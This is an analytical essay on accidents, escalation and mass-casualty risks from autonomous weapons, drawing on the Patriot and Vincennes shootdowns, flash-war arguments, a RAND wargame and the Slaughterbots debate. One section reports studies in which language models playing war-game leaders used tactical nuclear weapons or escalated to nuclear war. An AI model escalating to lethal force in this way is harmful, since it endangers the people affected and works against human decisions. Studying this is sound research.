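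Commanders now wanted a second check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby, which it had probably found with its own seeker.

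The standby rule was a sensible response to the Tornado's loss, but it gave a routine order to prepare the effect of an order to fire. It also left commanders mistaken about how many steps remained before a launch.

Lewis (2018) instead says in *AI and Autonomy in War* that the software mistook the F/A-18 itself for a ballistic missile, and that an operator approved the attack despite evidence to the contrary. Hawley's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and he worked on the Army's follow-up study. However, an Army board thought that the directing officer had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

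Patriot attacked 11 targets during the invasion, so these two mistakes made up 18% of its attacks. (Ding also counts the F-16 incident, which makes three out of 12.) But the coalition flew 41,000 sorties past 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so mistakes were very rare relative to the opportunities for them. A test with a few hundred aircraft could easily have missed a fault that rare.

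### Why automation is hard to supervise

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. When something does happen, they first have to work out what the system has been doing, which leaves little time to decide whether it is wrong. They also lose the skill of doing the job by hand, because the machine normally does it.

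Long periods without errors lead operators to trust the system more than its record justifies, a tendency known as automation bias, and to stop checking it. The Army's investigators criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". Training had consisted largely of drills in which the crew followed a set procedure and the machine was right, which gave operators little reason to look for mistakes.

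Automation can require more training, because operators have to understand both the battle and the software. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. US rules had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. He says developers could meet the requirement with little more than a person sitting at the console.

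After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications and increased oversight of decisions to fire. But it did not make the training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. By 2017, similar mistakes still occurred in tests whenever events departed from the script. Hawley came to doubt that any training could make people reliable supervisors of a complex automated system. He still thinks automatic mode is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

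Rushed training also contributed to a more recent accident, in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators found the accident entirely avoidable and blamed failed equipment as well as training. The case is better evidence about crews than about software, because neither cause is specific to automated weapons.

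Even less is clear about the three US F-15E fighters that went down over Kuwait in early March 2026, during the war with Iran. US Central Command attributed the losses to "apparent friendly fire" and said all six crew members had ejected safely. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* assumes that Kuwaiti ground-based air defences shot them down, but the military statement it quotes does not identify the weapon.

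### How far one error can spread

The Patriot accidents killed three people. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous weapon could do much more damage through the same kind of error, because it could keep attacking until someone corrected it or it ran out of ammunition. What he calls the weapon's damage potential depends on how destructive it is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long it takes a person to intervene.

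He compares weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to attack radars. The HARM, a missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. If its software mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, the missile can hit only something close to where the pilot aimed, and the pilot can decide not to fire another. A Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to encounter something it will misidentify, though it can still destroy only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles could make the same mistake repeatedly. If a person had to approve each shot, they could stop the drone after the first mistake.

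Copies of a weapon also share its faults. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down because nobody had tested the software for that crossing. People vary more, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make exactly the same mistake at once.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these two points matter. Suppose a drone carries four missiles and its software mistakes buses for military trucks. It comes across a bus every ten minutes, or six an hour. If it attacks without asking anyone, then:

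Wrong attacks = number of drones × the smaller of (buses per hour × hours until correction) and (missiles per drone)

| Situation | Calculation | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves one strike, sees the mistake and stops | | 1 |
| One autonomous drone, stopped after half an hour | 1 × (6 × 0.5) | 3 |
| 100 autonomous drones, stopped after half an hour | 100 × (6 × 0.5) | 300 |
| 100 autonomous drones that nobody can contact | 100 × 4 | 400 |

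These figures assume that the error has already happened, but software may make fewer errors than people. If 100 operators each judge one vehicle, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly attacking it, they will make two wrong attacks on average. The chance of ten or more is about 1 in 30,000.

If 100 copies of one program replace the operators, the copies share any fault in it. If there is a 2% chance that conditions that day trigger such a fault, the average is still two wrong attacks, but the copies make either none or 100, so the chance of ten or more is 2%. Two forces with the same average error rate can therefore have very different risks of disaster.

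In practice, forces with human operators and forces with autonomous weapons would differ less than this. Patriot crews had similar training and saw classifications from the same software, so their errors were not independent, and requiring their approval did not prevent the shooting down of the Tornado. Drones in different places would also meet different conditions, so a fault might affect only some of them. Scharre's argument is strongest for large numbers of identical weapons operating in similar conditions without reliable radio contact. None of the cases he describes is an accident of that kind, and in 2016 he considered autonomous weapons mostly a future technology.

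### Three explanations of military accidents

Scharre and Hawley both describe the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The loss of the F/A-18 fits well, since a false radar track, a new standby rule and an ambiguous order together caused it, and the launch followed too quickly for anyone to see how they combined.

A rival school studies "high-reliability organisations", which manage hazardous technology with few accidents. Hawley gives nuclear submarines, air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight decks as examples. Their staff expect things to go wrong, defer to whoever knows most about a problem and learn from small failures. On this view, the main problem with Patriot was its inexperienced and overconfident crews.

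Ding thinks both explanations start too late, because they focus on the people who use a weapon, when contractors and procurement officials may have made the most dangerous decisions years earlier. The US military has usually bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements at the start, a contractor builds to them, and its users test the software near the end. By then, correcting a confusing display or a dangerous fault may be too expensive.

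His clearest example is a Scud missile that Patriot failed to stop in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War. It hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software had grown as the computer ran, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles accurately. Specialists already knew of the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Even a better crew could not have been expected to notice the error.

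In the worst accident he examines, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar. The ship's automated combat system, Aegis, had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

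The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for adding an indicator, but his superiors refused. He had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. The Navy reviewed the software's requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

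Confusion over tracking numbers may also have contributed. Aegis seems to have given the airliner a new tracking number without alerting the crew, and assigned its old number to a US Navy plane landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have been told about a descending aircraft. This coincidence looks like a normal accident, though Ding points out that designers could have added an alert. Inexperience also played a part. One officer directing the ship's weapons was reportedly so uncomfortable with computers that he stuck notes on his screen.

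Ding finds a similar pattern in the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's touch-screen steering system confused the crew about who was steering the ship, and the Navy had not consulted its own experts on usability. The captain often ran the system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because he did not understand its automatic functions. This workaround made the ship less safe, although researchers who study high-reliability organisations tend to favour letting experienced staff bypass procedures.

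For contrast, he describes the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force software team had built it in short cycles with frequent user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded it, the team fixed it within 12 hours. This is weak support for his theory because it is one successful mission and the software did not control a weapon. He also does not compare similar weapons built by the two methods. The waterfall process was so common that it must have produced many safe systems too.

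His theory explains better than the other two why militaries leave known faults in place. The three theories also overlap. Hawley, one of Ding's main sources on Patriot, blames the crews' training and the waterfall process but also calls the shootdowns normal accidents. Better training or a working identification system might have saved the Tornado, but crews with only a minute to decide would still have depended heavily on the software.

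### Whether automation could make weapons safer

Lewis argues that people worry about the wrong risks. His report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, examines fears that military AI will destroy humanity, break the laws of war, leave nobody accountable or fail to tell soldiers from civilians. He rates the operational risk from these as "low", partly because general AI was far off, which was easier to assume in 2018 than it is now.

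The rest of his case does not depend on that forecast. A weapon operates within a system of planning, orders, legal review and rules about when to use force, and people can make an attack safer at each of these stages. In Afghanistan, analysts studied several hundred incidents in which international forces had harmed civilians. Commanders then changed their tactics and training, and their forces harmed fewer civilians. Much of the improvement came from making decisions earlier, so that soldiers had fewer to make under pressure.

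This is good evidence that human control can begin long before anyone pulls a trigger, but it comes from human soldiers. Patriot crews also operated under orders and rules, and the extra layer commanders added after the Tornado's loss helped cause the next accident. Lewis does warn about poor training data, overconfident operators and the difficulty of testing software that learns, and he thinks both militaries and the public neglect these problems.

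He also argues that AI could save civilians, many of whom die because soldiers mistake them for fighters. Software might catch some of those errors, or warn that civilians had entered a target area. The Vincennes case offers some support, because the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the computer had it right. But a computer with the right altitude might still have classified the airliner as hostile, and the Tornado's crew died because people believed a computer's error.

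Lewis suggests comparing the harm from automated and human decisions in the same kind of operation. This would be a fair test if it covered rare failures as well as the average. In the calculation above, if better software halved the chance of error to 1%, the 100 drones would make one wrong attack on average, half as many as the operators. But the chance of ten or more wrong attacks would still be 1 in 100, compared with about 1 in 30,000 for the operators.

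## Whether autonomous weapons could start or widen a war by accident

When an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, nobody mistook it for an attack on Britain, because the two countries were allies. Between rivals, the same mistake could look deliberate, and the other side's automated weapons might fire back before anyone had asked what happened. Writers on military AI call the extreme form of such escalation a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

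### The flash-war argument

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compared war with trading in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He argues that faster reactions are such an advantage in battle that rivals have good reason to hand decisions to machines, and that an accident could then send a conflict out of control. Battlefields have no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to halt trading. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside make the same comparison, as does *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), which adds that weapons that passed their tests individually could still cause a catastrophe together. It takes this point from *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), so the two papers are not independent support for it.

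Some supporters of military AI share the worry. The Arms Control Association quotes a US government commission that expected large benefits from autonomous weapons but wrote that their unchecked use "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation". The commission's 756-page report has four pages on ways to reduce that risk.

Written out in full, the argument has five premises, some of which these writers leave unstated.

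1. Rival states let their weapons decide when to fire.
2. Each state keeps its weapons' rules secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the two sides' weapons will react to each other.
3. The weapons exchange fire faster than people can judge what is happening.
4. Local fighting spreads to strategic forces, above all nuclear weapons.
5. No authority over both sides can order a halt.

Suppose two rivals fly armed drones along a disputed sea border. One side's drones fire at any aircraft that points a targeting radar at them for three seconds. The other side's drones switch on their targeting radar whenever an unknown aircraft comes within 20 kilometres. Both rules are defensible, and both sides may have tested their own drones thoroughly. But the first time two opposing drones come within 20 kilometres of each other, one will switch on its radar as a precaution and the other will respond as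 if attacked. Something similar happened in 2003 with a person on one side, when the F-16 pilot fired at the Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the plane.

### How far the comparison with markets holds

Some caution about forecasts is sensible. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, argues that exaggerated predictions have too much influence on the debate.

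States already let machines make some decisions to fire. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to attack targets without a human operator. How much this affects the risk of escalation depends on what the systems do. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, distinguishes systems that must act at machine speed, such as naval missile defence and automatic responses to cyberattacks, from those slow enough for a person to take part, such as drones that circle in search of a target. The article predicts that the slower kind will become the most common on battlefields. It also describes air and missile defences as less likely to escalate a conflict than offensive weapons, though they can still shoot down an airliner.

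Many of the reported uses of AI in the war in Ukraine give people information instead of replacing their decisions. *Tomorrow's Technology in Today's War* (Konaev, 2023) lists analysing data for targeting, processing enemy communications and facial recognition, along with cyber defence. These uses are also weak evidence about whether autonomous weapons could start a war, because this one was already under way.

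Secrecy is a bigger problem for militaries than for trading firms. Trading firms hide their programs from one another, but the programs interact every working day, and the exchange records what each one did. Rival militaries may not learn how each other's weapons react until somebody fires, and afterwards each side has only its own records. They do get some practice in peacetime, when their ships and aircraft often approach each other.

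Shared rules for these encounters would make it less important to understand the other side's software. In work for CNAS described by the news site Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, says the current rules are inadequate. Some agreements require precautions that an unmanned ship cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on duty at all times. Others cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

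The comparison with trading algorithms is weaker on speed. An order to sell shares travels between cities in thousandths of a second, but weapons have to cross the distance physically. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs an hour. Weapons also run out, so two patrols that have fired all their missiles can't keep fighting until someone sends more, whereas the high-frequency traders of 2010 could pass the same contracts back and forth indefinitely.

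The market comparison works best where an attack takes less time than deciding how to respond, as with cyberattacks, radio jamming, lasers and fighting at very short range. Seven minutes is also a short time to decide, and the crew of the Vincennes had about four.

The step from a local clash to a wider war is the least convincing, because escalation usually needs orders from the top. A government that learns its drones have been fighting by themselves can treat the incident as an accident, or at least stop there. Many Iranians believed that the Vincennes had attacked their airliner on purpose, yet Iran did not widen the war and accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. However, leaders have to rely on data from their own systems to judge who fired first, and a clash may leave them with worse options than they had before.

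Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe another way a small fight could grow. If machines do most of the fighting, fewer soldiers die, so starting a conflict carries less political risk at home. Evenly matched rivals may then fight each other more often at a low level, and each of these conflicts could escalate, even without an accident or great speed.

The strongest part of the argument is that no shared authority can order both sides to stop, especially since deaths cannot be reversed. A market-wide halt stops all trading firms at once, but a military that orders its weapons to stop first is exposed if the enemy's weapons keep firing, and a ceasefire can take days to negotiate. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez quotes Scharre asking, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" Scharre adds that nobody has a good answer.

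### RAND's wargame

RAND explored these questions in a wargame reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Huh Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that RAND used the game to examine whether a crisis can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions. The players represented governments in a future East Asia where China was the strongest power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems.

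In the moves recounted in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The US answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the US then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode, and China only watched.

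Next, on its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank a cargo ship with nobody on board. Japan and the US sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down unmanned aircraft taking part in the hunt. Japan and the US then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China replied with a large missile attack on their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory and the game ended, though the US side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

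RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". But speed has little visible role in the Sasakawa account, which is second-hand and much shorter than the original. Japan and the US decided to sink the submarine because they found China's behaviour unacceptable. The machines had contributed earlier, when an AI's plan baffled the other side and attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft seemed to carry little risk. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but she says it was "a different game" once people had died. This supports the idea of a slower route to war than the flash-war argument describes. On this route, machines make the first hostile acts confusing and seemingly low-risk, and people then retaliate.

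Players in the game also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, which suggests a motive for delegation besides speed. A ship that will fire by itself makes a threat more believable because its commander no longer has to choose to carry it out, but that also leaves less room to back down.

RAND thought escalation least likely where people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can intervene and losing a machine gives less reason to retaliate than losing a person. It thought escalation most likely where machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In its wargame, Japan and the US were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. Yet China kept the initiative throughout, so a military planner could easily conclude that caution is a disadvantage.

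All of this comes from one game, and different players might have ignored the loss of a cargo ship or backed down after the submarine sank. An essay in War on the Rocks describes wargame data as "fundamentally, human data". The machines in this game were imaginary future systems, so it is evidence of how people expect such weapons to behave and how they respond to them, but not of how real software would behave. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended running more scenarios.

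### Simulations with language models

Researchers have since used AI systems as the players in war games. In simulations by Kenneth Payne, language models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border dispute between two fictional nuclear powers, expecting the same result. In their first version, the models avoided war, though they set off nuclear weapons as demonstrations. When one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, without any demonstrations. They fought a nuclear war only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

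League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times. Unlike Payne's players, theirs could write any move instead of choosing from a menu, and at first had no set goal. League and Dawson therefore cannot tell whether escalation comes from the models, their training text or the design of the game. More runs of one model would not be enough to settle this, because every copy has the same biases. The models also sometimes repeated history. In a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation.

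Comparing language models with people is a useful check. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional US-China crisis and found differences between how they behaved and how language models simulating the players did. But the experts were also playing a game, and nobody knows how closely either group's behaviour would match a real government's.

Even a proven bias towards escalation in language models would have little bearing on the risk of flash wars. In these simulations, general-purpose models act as a head of government or an adviser, weighing up a crisis in words over several turns. A ship's missile-defence program compares radar tracks with a set of rules or learned patterns. It was not trained on books about nuclear strategy, so it cannot pick up their attitudes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists fast autonomous weapons and planners who rely on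 unreliable AI recommendations as separate concerns, and the simulations are relevant only to the second.

### How often a rare accident would happen

Machines could meet so often that even a very unlikely escalation would eventually occur. Let p be the chance that one encounter between two sides' weapons escalates, and n the number of encounters. If the encounters are independent:

Chance of at least one escalation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

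Suppose the chance p that an encounter escalates is 1 in 10,000, and there are 10,000 encounters. Each encounter then has a 0.9999 chance of not escalating. The chance that none of them escalates is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one escalation is about 63%. Both starting numbers are invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

| Chance per encounter | 1,000 encounters | 10,000 encounters | 50,000 encounters |
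|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Nobody knows which row is right. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 10,000, the two sides would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without an escalation, and a software update on either side could make those results outdated. The answer also depends on what counts as escalation. If 1 in 10,000 encounters leads to shooting, and 1 in 100 of those shootings leads to war, the chance of war per encounter is 1 in a million, which is the bottom row. Ships and aircraft with crews have dangerous encounters too, so automation adds only the difference between the risk with autonomous systems and the risk with crews.

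The assumption that encounters are independent is just as doubtful, because the same programs would meet repeatedly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the two sides' rules clash in a way that causes escalation in 1 of every 100 encounters, and a 99% chance that they never cause it. The average chance per encounter is still 1 in 10,000, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But the chance of at least one escalation in 10,000 encounters is about 1%, compared with 63% if the encounters were independent. If the rules do clash, the first escalation will probably come within 100 encounters, and more will follow unless somebody changes the rules.

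People's reactions to one encounter can also change the risk of the next. After one drone shoots down another, both sides may put their forces on alert, which makes the next encounter more dangerous, or they may be frightened enough to keep their drones apart. The formula accounts for neither response, so the 63% is best treated as a warning about large numbers of encounters, not as a forecast.

### Nuclear warning and command

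The largest harm would come from a mistake that led to nuclear war. A single nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Maas and colleagues think that combining AI with nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone are.

The best-known false alarm happened on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker that received satellite warnings when a screen flashed "MISSILE LAUNCH". The system indicated that the US had fired five missiles. Petrov's instructions were to report an attack to his superiors, but he told them it was a false alarm. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), he could not see why the US would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was right, and the satellites had probably registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

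Petrov expected a real US attack to involve many missiles, which the system did not take into account. Engineers could have programmed it to discount small attacks, but only if they had thought of it beforehand, and an enemy who discovered the rule could have exploited it. Petrov also had more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because a missile from the US would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive.

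The Petrov case is weaker evidence that one man prevented a nuclear war, because he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

A warning system for rare events is hard to trust because most of its alarms can be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, that a real attack comes on 1 day in 1,000,000, and that the system never misses an attack. In a million days it will give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so each alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. Software that cut false alarms to a tenth would raise that chance to only about 9%. Most alarms would still be false, but operators who had seen fewer false alarms might be less inclined to doubt the next one.

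Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions, but AI can influence those decisions without being connected to a launcher. RAND (2020) points out that an AI could advise people on whether to escalate. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a group of experts feared commanders might order a strike because an AI assistant had worked from wrong information. The commander would formally have made the decision, just as the Patriot crew did.

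The same experts worried about AI that works well. Software that combines satellite pictures with other data could help one country find another's missile launchers. The second country might then fear losing its launchers in a first strike and feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. This danger comes from what leaders believe about the software, so it could arise even if the software never made a mistake.

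The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2019) discusses conventional uses of AI as a separate influence on nuclear escalation. An autonomous vessel hunting enemy submarines, for instance, might attack one that carried nuclear missiles. People in the other government would still have to decide how to respond, but they could not easily tell whether the attack was an accident or the start of an attempt to disarm their country. This is probably the most plausible way for a clash of narrow systems to lead to nuclear war, because the mistake would affect the weapons a government most fears losing.

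Automation could also slow a nuclear crisis down. Software that compared satellite warnings with radar data in seconds would leave leaders more of the half hour to think. It could also flag an attack that makes no military sense, as Petrov did, or require confirmation from a second kind of sensor before an order went out. These are good reasons not to treat all automation in nuclear command as dangerous. But the extra minutes help only if leaders use them to think, and a military that gets faster warnings may plan for faster launches instead.

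A weapon that guarantees retaliation could give a government much more time to decide how to respond to a warning. RAND describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone intended to cross the ocean and strike the US coast after an American first strike. At the 100 kilometres an hour that RAND suggests, a voyage of 6,000 kilometres would take two and a half days. A government that trusted such a weapon to retaliate even if the government itself were destroyed would have less reason to launch missiles on the first warning. But the drone has to be largely autonomous because communication under water is difficult, and a government that sent it out because of a false alarm might be unable to call it back.

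## Autonomous weapons as a means of killing on a large scale

An autonomous weapon could cause a disaster without malfunctioning or starting a war by accident, if someone used it to kill as many people as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers this the main danger. He joined the campaign against these weapons in 2013 and says it made a strategic mistake by concentrating on civilians whom the weapons might accidentally hit (Russell, 2022).

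### Russell's scaling argument

Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, calls a weapon scalable if its owner can do more harm simply by having more of it. His contrasting example is the Kalashnikov rifle. A million rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and an army of that size needs a whole state to support it. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them.

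Remotely piloted drones are limited in the same way as rifles, because each needs somebody's attention:

Attacks at one time = the smaller of (weapons available) and (operators × weapons each operator can supervise)

Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones and 200 operators. If each operator flies one drone, 200 drones can attack at once. If software does most of the flying and each operator supervises ten drones, 2,000 can. If nobody supervises them, all 10,000 can attack, and the army can increase that number by buying more drones, without training more operators.

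Autonomous weapons do not need very capable software to kill on a large scale. Russell compares the software to a chess program, whose programmers start the game but do not choose the moves. He adds that an army can be satisfied with a weapon that works 80% of the time, whereas a self-driving car must hardly ever make a mistake.

Russell expects small, cheap autonomous weapons aimed at people to let a small group kill on a scale that used to require a state, and choose its victims by age, sex or ethnic group. In his view, deaths in a conflict could also climb from 10 to 100,000 without anyone crossing a line as obvious as the first use of a nuclear weapon. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he says he is not very worried about swarms of robotic tanks, because a tank costs about $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to destroy a city.

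The argument also weakens a common defence of autonomous weapons, that they would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Russell replies that this assumes armies would use them in the same places and as often as they use soldiers. If an army makes 1,000 strikes and 10% hit the wrong people, that is 100 wrong strikes. If better software halves the error rate but the army makes 10,000 strikes because they have become cheap, the number of wrong strikes rises to 500.

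Russell probably underestimates how many people a large attack would need. People still have to make, store and maintain the weapons and bring them within range. A government has plenty of people for this, but a terrorist group may not, so removing the pilots helps governments more, and small groups less, than Russell's "few people" suggests.

### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Russell calls autonomous weapons potential weapons of mass destruction. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who specialises in unmanned systems, examines whether the label fits drone swarms. He defines a drone swarm as a group of drones that share information and adjust their behaviour to one another. He focuses on armed, fully autonomous swarms, which move by themselves and choose their own targets.

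The US government alone has used 20 definitions of a weapon of mass destruction, so Kallenborn starts by identifying three reasons for treating nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differently from other weapons.

| Test | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Armed, fully autonomous swarms |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of harm | Can easily cause mass casualties | Pass, because a large enough swarm can exceed any threshold |
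| Morality | Hard to use without killing civilians | Pass for now, because software cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters |
| Method of action | Disease, poison or radiation | Fail, because they use ordinary explosives and bullets |

On the second test, software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, and then a soldier from a farmer who owns a rifle. It would also have to recognise that a wounded soldier may no longer be a lawful target. Mobility makes errors more dangerous. In Kallenborn's example, an automatic gun turret on the Antarctic ice threatens almost nobody while it is fixed in place, but it would be a danger to people if it had wheels and moved into a research station.

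He concludes that two passes are enough. The label would have legal effects, since treaties already ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and orbit. It might also change what the public will support. In a 2012 poll, 17% of Americans wanted their country to intervene militarily in Syria, but 63% said they would support intervention if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

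The first test is too easy to pass. Kallenborn's example is a swarm of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles, but 10,000 piloted aircraft with the same weapons would also pass, and air forces are not classed as weapons of mass destruction. Russell's point that an attack needs so few people is a better reason for putting swarms in a separate category.

On the second test, Kallenborn objects to swarms that cannot tell people apart, while Russell fears swarms that can do so well enough to kill every member of one group. Better recognition software would resolve Kallenborn's objection but make the massacre Russell fears easier. A classification that depends on poor software could therefore stop applying just as the weapons became more dangerous.

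Drones armed with explosives leave no infection or fallout behind, and defenders can stop them with ordinary weapons and barriers. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn says that states might hang nets everywhere if such drones became common. He thinks nuclear weapons would remain a more reliable deterrent, because an attacker could not be sure that a swarm would get through.

### The "Slaughterbots" dispute

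Russell decided to make a film after a senior US defence official assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films, which Russell had never claimed they would do. He told Crowder (2017) that he wanted to show weapons that turn into weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

The film *Slaughterbots*, funded by the Future of Life Institute, came out in November 2017. In it, a company boss demonstrates a tiny drone that finds and kills a particular person, and unknown attackers then use such drones against university students and members of the US Congress. It had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to Kallenborn. Russell first showed it at UN talks in Geneva, where the Russian ambassador told him such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

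Scharre disagreed with both of them. His reply, which appears in part in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), calls the film good propaganda and a poor argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed and that nothing could keep crude versions from terrorists. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he rejected:

1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
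2. No effective defence against them exists.
3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He wrote that governments were already working on ways to jam, shoot down and catch small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film.

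Russell and colleagues published a response, which is quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). They pointed out that a US company was already mass-producing Switchblade, a small drone for attacking people that still needed a radio link to its operator. They doubted that governments could quickly develop cheap defences over wide areas, citing the German bombing of Britain in 1940–41, when British defences were at most 1.5% effective after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties. They also noted that Islamic State had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, enough to buy millions of such weapons on a black market if one existed.

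### How the predictions have fared

Russell and colleagues were mostly right about production. Russia and Ukraine have deployed millions of drones since 2022, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). Scharre's narrower claim still holds, because no government is known to have built small drones specifically for massacres. But Russell and colleagues also warned that armies could use battlefield drones against civilians, and this has happened. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians with drones around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Human pilots flew those drones, so better accuracy would not have protected the victims.

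Defences have worked better than Russell and colleagues expected. A photograph in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) shows a Russian drone caught in a net above a road in eastern Ukraine, a defence similar to Scharre's chicken wire. In April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones at Israel, along with missiles. Israel said it and its allies had stopped 99% of the drones and missiles combined, far more than 1.5%. However, Iran's drones were large and took hours to arrive, and few countries have defences like Israel's.

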